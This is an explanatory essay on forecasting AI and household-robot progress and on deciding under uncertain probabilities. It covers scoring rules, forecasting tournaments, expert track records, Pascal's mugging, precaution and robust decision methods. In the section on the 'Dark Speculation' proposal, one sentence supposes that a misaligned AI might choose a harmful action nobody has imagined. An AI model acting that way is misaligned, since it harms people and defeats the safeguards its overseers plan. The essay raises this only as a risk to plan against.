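A range can also distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses has good reason to give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. For an untested coin that may be biased in either direction, 50% reflects little more than ignorance of the bias. Supporters of imprecise probabilities would give the tested coin 50% and the untested coin a range as wide as 0 to 100%.

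Defenders of precise probabilities reply that single numbers can capture this difference too. One more toss should hardly change the estimate for the tested coin, but it could change the estimate for the unknown one a good deal. That is a fair answer, but a reader who sees only "50%" in a published forecast can't tell how much evidence supports it.

A wide range can still rule out some views. The robot's range of 17% to 59% excludes both a 5% estimate and a 90% estimate, although it includes both "probably not" and "probably". Its lower end would pass 50% only if every condition were at least 87% likely. New evidence could make the range more useful. If an independent test produced a result with a likelihood ratio of 10, the range would become 67% to 94%, and everyone on the committee would then think the robot more likely than not.

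Evidence can't narrow a range of 0 to 100%, because Bayes' rule never moves a committee member who starts at exactly 0 or 100%. Even without those two members, a committee with others arbitrarily close to both ends would stay just as divided after any ordinary test. A forecaster has to risk being wrong to say anything useful. Tversky and Kahneman describe a good forecast as a compromise between a single figure, which is sure to be wrong, and an interval too broad to be informative. They note that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider one is more likely to come true.

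People often have to act before the range narrows. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. A city deciding whether to retrain its cleaners can first check whether its decision would differ at 17% and 59%. If it would, the city may need a rule for acting on a range, and the most useful research is on whichever of the five conditions widens the range most.

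## How accurate forecasts of AI and robots have been

The household robot's range of 17% to 59% depends on judgments about five conditions. One way to decide whose judgment to trust is to check how their earlier forecasts turned out. Several checks of forecasts about AI software show that most forecasters underestimated progress. Fewer forecasts about robots have reached their target dates, and of those, some predicted too much progress and others too little.

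### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome:

> Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A perfect score is again 0, and all others are negative.

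Suppose a robot passes a test, and five people had given it different chances of passing.

| Chance given to a pass | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0% | 1 | Minus infinity |

A forecast of 1% gets almost the same Brier score as a forecast of 0%. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no other forecasts can offset.

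Both scores reward honesty. If someone believes the chance is 20% but reports r, the Brier score they should expect is

> 0.2(1 − r)² + 0.8r² = 0.16 + (r − 0.2)²

This expected score is lowest when r is 20%, so giving a higher or lower answer makes it worse. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property *proper*.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked against outcomes until then. *Reciprocal scoring* avoids the wait by rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In some trials, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. It assumes that extra effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess each other's answers. The second assumption becomes doubtful once a tournament has published its results, because the next group can copy the old medians.

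### The 2022 tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people spent four months of 2022 forecasting catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and used reciprocal scoring. The participants were 80 *superforecasters*, who had excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics, and 89 experts on particular dangers such as AI or pandemics. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

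The median AI expert ended with an estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster ended with 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The organisers reported that few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four questions were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

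| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the logarithmic score would be −3.8 for the superforecasters and −2.5 for the experts. But these four questions count as far fewer than four independent tests, because anyone who underestimated language models would have done badly on all of them.

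The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but individuals did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about extinction. The near-term results so far don't show whether to believe the 3% or the 0.38%, but more questions come due in 2030.

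### Forecasts of AI software since 2025

The largest review of more recent forecasts is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who writes about AI and careers, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
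| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
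| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that many readers thought far too fast, was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

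He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. On a steady curve, going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so AI may be close to mastering a test even when its scores are still low.

In his review, forecasters' stated ranges did better than their central guesses. Three of his own five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two predicted slower progress than occurred. Most forecasters, Todd included, also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

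The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys forecasters every month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters expected more from AI than they had nine months earlier, and that superforecasters had raised their forecasts about twice as much. The median expert expected AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey had closed, on 8 May, a new model was measured at 3.1 hours.

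The panel's median expert also expects artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it comes this century. But the definition covers only jobs that are mainly non-physical, so the date doesn't apply to a robot that cleans bathrooms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports another survey, which asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters were more worried than experts on this question, with a median forecast of 70% against 62%.

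### Does slow forecasting of software mean robots will come early?

Todd's table is not enough to conclude that forecasts about robots are also too slow. On the climate questions, the same people who underestimated AI in 2022 overestimated hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines. Shifting all their forecasts toward faster progress would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate ones worse.

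Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, describes a similar pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known forecast from 2021. Its technical predictions were mostly right, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but its predictions about politics and culture mostly weren't. Skill at predicting one part of AI's future may not extend to others.

Robots, unlike software, also have to be built, and production can grow much faster than use. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) reports that production of humanoid robots rose tenfold in 2025, while their real-world use rose by only 10%.

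Still, robots run on software, so it makes sense to adjust the parts of a forecast that depend on it. Of the five conditions for the household robot, transfer and reliability depend heavily on software, dexterity depends on it partly, and durable hands depend on it much less. Suppose someone gave every condition 80% and then decided they had underestimated AI. They might raise transfer and reliability to 90% and leave the other three at 80%, which would raise the combined probability from 33% to 0.8³ × 0.9², or 41%. Raising all five to 90% would give 59%, but little in the software record supports the extra 18 percentage points.

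### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Few people have made as many dated predictions about physical machines as Rodney Brooks. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of them, on self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. He updated the predictions in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

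| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in mid-2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 at the earliest | Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 at the earliest | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | Almost no city has considered it |
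| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | Between 2022 and 2026 | Both companies have paused flights |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 at the earliest | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | In use by 2028 at the earliest | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration in 2026 at the earliest, an expensive product in 2030 and an affordable one in 2035 | No laboratory demonstration |

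Brooks counts nearly all his "no earlier than" dates as correct. Many readers in 2018 thought he was a pessimist, but he says he was slightly too optimistic.

This is a good record, but "no earlier than" predictions are much easier to get right than they look, because they fail only if something happens early. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have done at least as well without giving a useful date. Predictions that something will happen by a given year are riskier. Of the two in the table, the one about space tourism has failed, and Brooks thinks the one about cities is in grave danger of failing. His dates for robots in the home are therefore better evidence that the robots won't arrive very early than of when they will arrive.

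Brooks's most disputed prediction, made in 2018, was that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032, even within a limited part of a major US city. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concedes that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco by January 2025. He doesn't count it as a miss because remote staff help the cars out of trouble. When a power cut knocked out the city's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at once that they blocked junctions. Still, a passenger who only wants a ride home without a driver could reasonably say Brooks was wrong by seven years.

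Brooks says he also didn't foresee how fast launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, growth of 38% a year. Physical technology can exceed an expert's expectations too, at least once the machines work and one company has strong reasons to build and fly more of them.

He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available between 2030 and 2040 (he added "I hope!" to the later year). The running example's deadline, the end of 2035, falls in the middle of that range. He has since become more pessimistic, predicting in 2025 that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. "Pathetic" is too vague to score, and a robot with hands much worse than ours might still do the dishes.

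His remark about home robots may already need revising. He wrote in July that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways, but in September Figure ran a test in 30 real, rented homes. The test doesn't meet his standard, which is that a robot can get around almost any home, including one with steps and clutter.

### Dates that companies missed

Brooks also tracks 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017 about self-driving cars. Eighteen of them were for 2025 or earlier. By his count, none has come true, even late.

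Applying Laplace's rule to 18 failures gives the next such promise a 1 in 20 chance of being kept. That is probably too low. The executives all underestimated how hard driving is, so their failures are closer to one large mistake than to 18 separate ones. Brooks uses the list to show how strong the hype was, so it may also leave out cautious predictions. His strict definition of "driverless" must also account for some of the failures.

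The accuracy of more recent promises has varied widely between companies. In October 2025 Musk said that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. A month later he said the fleet would double, to about 60. Tesla had also hoped to offer the service in six more cities by then, and reached none of them. Waymo promised to add two cities in 2025 and added both. Waymo was extending a service that already worked, whereas Tesla still needed a safety monitor in the car. Similarly, a promise to double the number of homes served by a working household robot would deserve more trust than a promise to build the first such robot.

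Musk's dates for humanoids have slipped too. In July 2024 he wrote that Tesla would have "genuinely useful" humanoids working in its own factories in 2025. By his own account none existed that November, and his latest date is the last quarter of 2027. His target has moved back about two years in less than two and a half years, so it is hardly any closer.

Todd's rule is to allow up to three times as long as AI company leaders say something will take. The car executives' forecasts would have needed a much larger allowance. The rule may suit a robot maker's claims about software, but there is no evidence that it suits claims about factories and robot hands.

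Sceptical forecasts have also been wrong. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reviews a prediction that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, though companies may have struggled to find customers as predicted.

### Running came early and laundry came late

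Surveys of AI researchers have included a few physical milestones. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker, and when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets. The median answers were around 2022 for the laundry and 2028 for the race.

The researchers expected robots to reach the laundry milestone before the running one, but they had the order wrong. In April 2026, a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record. It didn't quite reach the running milestone, because the best human runners go faster over 5 km and its race was only for robots, but its result suggests that the 2028 forecast was about right or slightly late. Robots still fold laundry much more slowly than people, more than four years after the forecast date for that milestone.

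Two milestones are too few to measure the bias in expert forecasts about robots. But the errors fit what has happened since in robotics, where walking and navigation have advanced faster than handling objects. Correcting all robot forecasts by the same amount would also be a mistake. Someone who had looked only at the error in the laundry forecast would have moved the race forecast back into the 2030s.

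### What forecasters on Metaculus expect

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a question titled *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, about whether a robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000. The combined forecast rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. By Bayes' rule, a rise that large requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Falling prices for Chinese humanoids, many of which already cost less than $20,000, could explain much of the rise. The headline question doesn't specify how well the robot must perform the tasks it has learned, so a cheap robot that fails at half of them might count.

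By October 2025, 23 people had answered Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024). Their combined estimate was that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold worldwide for household work before 2031. Brooks mentions a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take about 13 million humanoids, nearly four times the Metaculus estimate for the whole world.

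In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters also gave two probabilities for events in war before 2031: a 50% chance that some country's forces would deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone, and a 25% chance that Russian or Ukrainian forces would deploy a million ground robots in a single year. Ukraine used about 15,000 ground robots in 2025 and expected to use 30,000 in 2026. To reach a million in 2030, the 2026 number would have to grow 2.4-fold every year. American production of fighter planes grew slightly faster than that in the Second World War, so 25% isn't absurd.

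All four questions are about prices or quantities. A million ground robots steered remotely by soldiers would resolve one of them, even if robots got no better at acting on their own. Sales of household humanoids could likewise reach 3.47 million with remote operators doing the difficult parts.

### The case against putting numbers on unprecedented events

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), is the best-known case against such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on an estimate nobody can justify to those affected, not to forecasting in general. They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

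An *inductive* estimate is based on past cases, as when an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI-caused extinction has no suitable reference class, because we can't learn from past cases whether people could lose control of a very capable AI.

A *deductive* estimate comes from a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. AI risk depends on inventions and government actions, which no comparable theory covers.

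That leaves *subjective* estimates, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasters who can't explain a number may still ask people to trust it because they have a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on elections wouldn't make anyone believe the same person's forecast of an alien landing. They add that errors about rare events are especially hard to detect from a forecaster's record.

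They support this last point by calculating how many forecasts it would take for Forecaster F to have a 95% chance of a better score than Forecaster G. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G also knows it but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Let G's minimum of 0.01 be called ε. F and G differ on only a fraction ε of events, and F's expected advantage in the logarithmic score on those events is also around ε. Averaged over all events, the advantage is around ε², or 0.0001. Luck makes the average score over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N). This variation has to be smaller than the advantage, so N must be around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, the advantage is only around ε³, and N rises to a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that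 nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks.

### How strong is the calculation?

The arithmetic is about right for the situation they describe, but they chose a very unfavourable one. F and G forecast *different* events, so luck on everyday questions swamps the tiny difference between them. If they forecast the same events, they give identical answers to all the everyday questions, and the luck cancels. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, F's average advantage would be about 0.0025 per question and the difference in their scores would typically vary by about 0.05. The number needed is then

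> (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100

where 1.645 is the standard multiplier for a 95% chance.

A simpler check needs only one forecaster. By the rule of three, if someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none happens, either the forecaster was unlucky or 1% was too high. This check can detect exaggerated small risks, but it takes hundreds of well-chosen questions.

Asking people that many questions would be expensive, but AI forecasters can answer them cheaply. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that could easily have been chance. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that such results come from ordinary questions, and that researchers still need to find out how well the skill carries over to unusual ones.

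The same doubt limits what we can learn from testing people. A thousand questions about bank failures and chemical spills would show who exaggerates those risks, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every result and still deny that it shows who is right about extinction. The near-zero correlations in the 2022 tournament support them so far.

Their other complaint about scoring is weaker. They say that the logarithmic score's infinite penalty pushes forecasters who are unsure of a risk towards the top of their range, but a proper scoring rule rewards them for reporting the average. Someone who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be right should report about 0.5%. In ratio terms that is much closer to the top, but it is also the probability their beliefs imply, as with the factory in the last section whose safety report might be wrong.

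Narayanan and Kapoor also advise trusting forecasting experts over AI experts, if we trust either, but the resolved questions give little support for this. The two groups were equally accurate overall, and the AI experts were clearly more accurate on the four questions about AI.

### Milestones and silent estimates

One reply to the essay is that forecasters can be scored on intermediate events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They think a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will predict later ones well, because milestones are neither unique nor rare. But they worry that a milestone can be worded so that reaching it means little. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and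 computer science.

The household robot is a milestone in this sense. It has reference classes, even if they give different estimates, and Figure or anyone else can repeat the test every year. A forecaster could publish probabilities now that robots will reach 70%, 80% and 90% success on the same chores in new homes by the end of 2028, and readers could score all three forecasts long before 2035. The essay's argument is much stronger against claims about self-copying factories, which have hardly any intermediate results to score.

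Another reply is that people who refuse to put a number on the risk still rely on a judgment about it. The essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented beneath it that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about which policies raise it, and that policies should also work tolerably well if the risk turns out to be high.

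The reader has found a real tension, though Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. A person can hold that principle without any view about how likely extinction is. But a government that follows it still spends some amount on the danger, possibly nothing, and that amount makes sense only if the probability of extinction is below some level. Leaving that level unstated makes it harder to check or dispute.

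## Deciding what to do about a possibility of unknown probability

People often have to act on a claim about future AI before anyone can agree on how likely it is. For example, a regulator might have to decide whether to require a containment system for the planned self-copying factory whose safety report may be flawed.

### When a precaution pays

To find an *expected value*, we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If containment costs 1 unit of money and would prevent a loss of 1,000, it pays when

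> probability of the loss × 1,000 > 1

or when the probability is above 0.1%. If the system would work only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. The safety report put the factory's risk at one in a million, and allowing for a flaw in the report raised it to 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. Containment doesn't pay at either figure, though at 0.05% it would pay if the loss were more than 2,000 units.

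Suppose instead that experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 5%. At the lowest estimate, the expected loss is 0.1 units, so containment costs 0.9 units more than it saves. At the highest, the expected loss is 50 units, so containment saves a net 49 units. The possible saving is much larger than the possible waste, but the reasoning that would justify paying for containment on that basis would also justify paying for every other precaution with a range this wide, and there could be thousands of them.

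Evidence about the probability is therefore valuable. Suppose the probability is either 0.01% or 5%. A regulator who thinks these equally likely will pay 1 unit for containment. A perfectly accurate study would let the regulator skip containment if the probability turned out to be 0.01%. This would save 0.9 units half the time, so the study is worth up to 0.45 units.

Another regulator gives the 5% figure only a 1 in 100 chance of being right. The average probability is then 0.06%, so this regulator goes without containment and expects to lose 0.6 units. With the study, the expected cost falls to 0.11 units, so the study is worth 0.49 units. The study would be worth most, about 0.88 units, to someone who gave the 5% figure a 1.8% chance of being right, because for that person containment costs about as much as the expected loss without it.

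A study is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Research that lowered the top of the experts' range from 5% to 2% would still leave the 0.1% threshold within that range.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

Maximizing expected value leads to strange choices when somebody can make the stakes as large as they like. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines the mathematician Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger says he has magical powers and will reward Pascal tomorrow if he hands over his wallet now. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, more than the one Pascal would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

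The problem arises even though the mugger's powers are finite, and it would arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, arguing from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it. Someone could use the same reasoning to demand any precaution against a factory by claiming that it has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of ruining a large enough future.

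Pascal could ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But whether a risk falls below the cut-off can depend on how we divide it up. If the factory has a 1 in 2 million chance of getting out of control on any given day, a regulator with this cut-off would ignore the risk every day. Over ten years, the risk adds up to about 0.18%, which is enough to justify containment.

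He could also give larger promises lower probabilities. He does this early in the story, when he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times. His mistake is to later accept a single probability for any promise, however large. If a promise ten times as large is always at most a tenth as likely to be kept, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits Robin Hanson with a "leverage penalty" of this kind. Yudkowsky objected that it could penalise claims that are probable enough to act on. For example, an astronomer who says an asteroid will hit the Earth unless we deflect it is making a claim about eight billion lives, and a strict penalty might lead us to dismiss that claim even after several telescopes had confirmed the asteroid's path.

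Pascal's remaining option is to limit how much any outcome can matter. If no reward can be worth more than a million happy days to him, the mugger's offer is worth almost nothing. But differences above the limit then stop counting. A government that treated a billion deaths as the worst possible loss would have no reason to prefer a disaster that killed one billion people to one that killed eight billion.

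Few decisions about robots come anywhere near these numbers. Between 0.01% and 5%, the main problem is that nobody knows which figure to use.

### Precaution in weak and strong forms

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for acting on serious threats before the science is settled. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster, 2021) quotes two well-known versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a weak form because it rules out one reason for delay without requiring any particular action. The 1998 Wingspread Statement is stronger because it calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect. A still stronger form requires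 the developer to prove that a technology is safe.

To use the principle to recommend for or against a proposed remedy, we need a description of the harm and some evidence that it could happen. We first check whether the evidence meets a minimum standard. Hopster thinks the evidence for fears about the health effects of 5G phone networks does not, however terrible the imagined effects. If the evidence meets the standard, the worse the harm would be, the less further evidence we need before acting. The remedy must also be in proportion to the threat and must not do more harm than the threat would.

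Critics object that the decision then depends entirely on where the minimum lies. Two nearly identical estimates on either side of it could lead to a ban in one case and no action in the other. Hopster answers that the boundary can be vague and still have clear cases on both sides. 5G is a clear case, but the self-copying factory and many other claims about future AI are not. A strong form can also forbid every option. If a regulator bans automated factories because they might make weapons, it gives up the vaccines they might have made, so Hansson's test of alternative effects is useful here too.

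Hopster recommends the principle only where the possibility of serious harm is real but the probabilities are unclear, and prefers ordinary cost–benefit analysis where they are clear.

### Sorting possibilities without ranking them

The philosopher Gregor Betz has developed a method for cases in which scientists can say what is possible but not how probable it is. In *What's the worst case?*, Betz (2010) applies it mainly to climate change. According to Curry (2010), Betz compares two ways of choosing scenarios. One is to accept only scenarios that we can infer from existing knowledge, which may miss surprises. The other is to accept any scenario that existing knowledge doesn't rule out, which lets in many fanciful ones.

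Betz's solution is to distinguish kinds of possibility by sorting scenarios into three groups: those shown to be consistent with our background knowledge, those shown to be inconsistent with it, and those shown to be neither. For example, an automated factory switching to making weapons parts is consistent with what we know, because ordinary factories have done it. A factory that copies itself in a nanosecond is inconsistent with known physics. Nobody has settled whether a factory could copy itself from ore within weeks, so that scenario belongs in the third group. The sorted list includes the worst case that nobody has ruled out.

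We still need a rule for choosing what to do. One that Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, discusses is to take a weighted average of the best and worst cases:

> score = β × value of best case + (1 − β) × value of worst case

Suppose that building the factory gains 100 units in the best case and loses 1,000 in the worst, and that not building it gains and loses nothing. Building gets the higher score only if β is above about 91%. β measures how much weight someone chooses to give the best case, not how likely that case is, so they can't work out the right β from evidence about the factory.

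Dethier (2023) argues in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models* that treating the models' results as mere possibilities understates what we know. Climate models going back to the 1970s have predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well, which is evidence about what will probably happen, not just what could. Treating results as mere possibilities also prevents us from using the models to find the limits of what is really possible. Dethier compares this to rounding, which causes errors if we do it at every step of a calculation instead of at the end. A forecaster might likewise use rough probabilities throughout and report only possibilities if the final numbers look too precise.

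Sorting claims by whether they have been ruled out leaves out how likely they are. For example, nobody has ruled out a success rate of either 60% or 100% for Figure's robots on chores next year, but 60% is much closer to the current 56%.

### Testing a plan against many futures

*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, starts from plans instead of a forecast. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The method needs several plans, the goals they should meet, and a model that calculates how each plan would turn out under many different assumptions. Analysts test every plan under every set of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it. They end up with a description of those conditions for each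 plan and, ideally, a plan that does tolerably well under almost all the assumptions.

This example uses three futures, though a real analysis may use thousands. The costs below, in millions of dollars, are invented for a city whose cleaners might lose their jobs.

| Plan | No useful robot by 2040 | Useful robots, but very expensive | Cheap robots spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 100 |
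| Retrain all cleaners now | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Survey cleaners now, and retrain them once a good robot costs under $20,000 | 2 | 6 | 50 |

If the city will accept a plan that costs up to $15 million more than the best plan for each future, only the third plan qualifies in all three futures. The city can choose it without deciding how likely each future is.

The method fails if the list leaves out an important future. For example, cheap robots might spread within a year, before the city could retrain anyone. The third plan might then cost $95 million, compared with $40 million for retraining now. The result also depends on how much extra cost the city will tolerate. If it would accept only $5 million more than the best plan, none of the three would qualify.

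### Asking insurers to price invented disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find missing scenarios and then quantify them. The method is meant to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

Their model is a US government exercise on terrorism insurance. In 2024, the government asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and a large quantity of radioactive caesium, and the scenario specified the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, even though no such attack had ever happened.

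For AI, one group would write equally detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine these estimates with the record of real events, publish the result and begin another round.

For instance, the writers might describe a faulty overnight update that makes 100,000 household robots leave gas stoves on. If underwriters gave this a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and put the damage at $20 billion, the expected loss would be $20 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare such an estimate with that of an analyst who does no organised speculation and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. The analyst's estimate is too low by

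> (1 − π) × yearly frequency × average damage

With π at 20%, that is $16 million a year.

They keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical. This seems wise, since Tversky and Kahneman found that adding details to the description of a disaster made people think it more likely. The writers should also show where somebody could have stopped the disaster, for example by testing the update on a few robots first, because those points suggest safeguards.

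The estimates are the weak part of the proposal. In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimated how much damage a bomb would do in central Atlanta, and they know a lot about the buildings there. Estimating how often AI will cause a new kind of disaster is much harder, and there are no outcomes to check the estimates against. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the damage estimates but assume that they average out to zero. More rounds won't remove a mistake that all the underwriters make.

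Carpenter and colleagues point out other problems. Writers may prefer stories that are dramatic or resemble events they already know. Malicious people could learn from published scenarios, and a misaligned AI might choose a harmful action that nobody has imagined. They also warn regulators not to adopt the strictest possible rule just because somebody has written a story about the end of the world. The paper sets out a mathematical model and a procedure, but nobody has yet used the procedure to collect insurers' estimates for AI, so we don't know how much insurers would disagree.

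### Waiting for an ability to appear

Governments and companies can also agree in advance to pay for a precaution only once AI reaches a certain ability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these *if-then commitments*, explains them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Each commitment names a dangerous ability and the safeguards a developer must have ready for any model with it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. People who expect the ability next year and people who think it will never come can both accept this, because the second group expects to pay for little more than testing.

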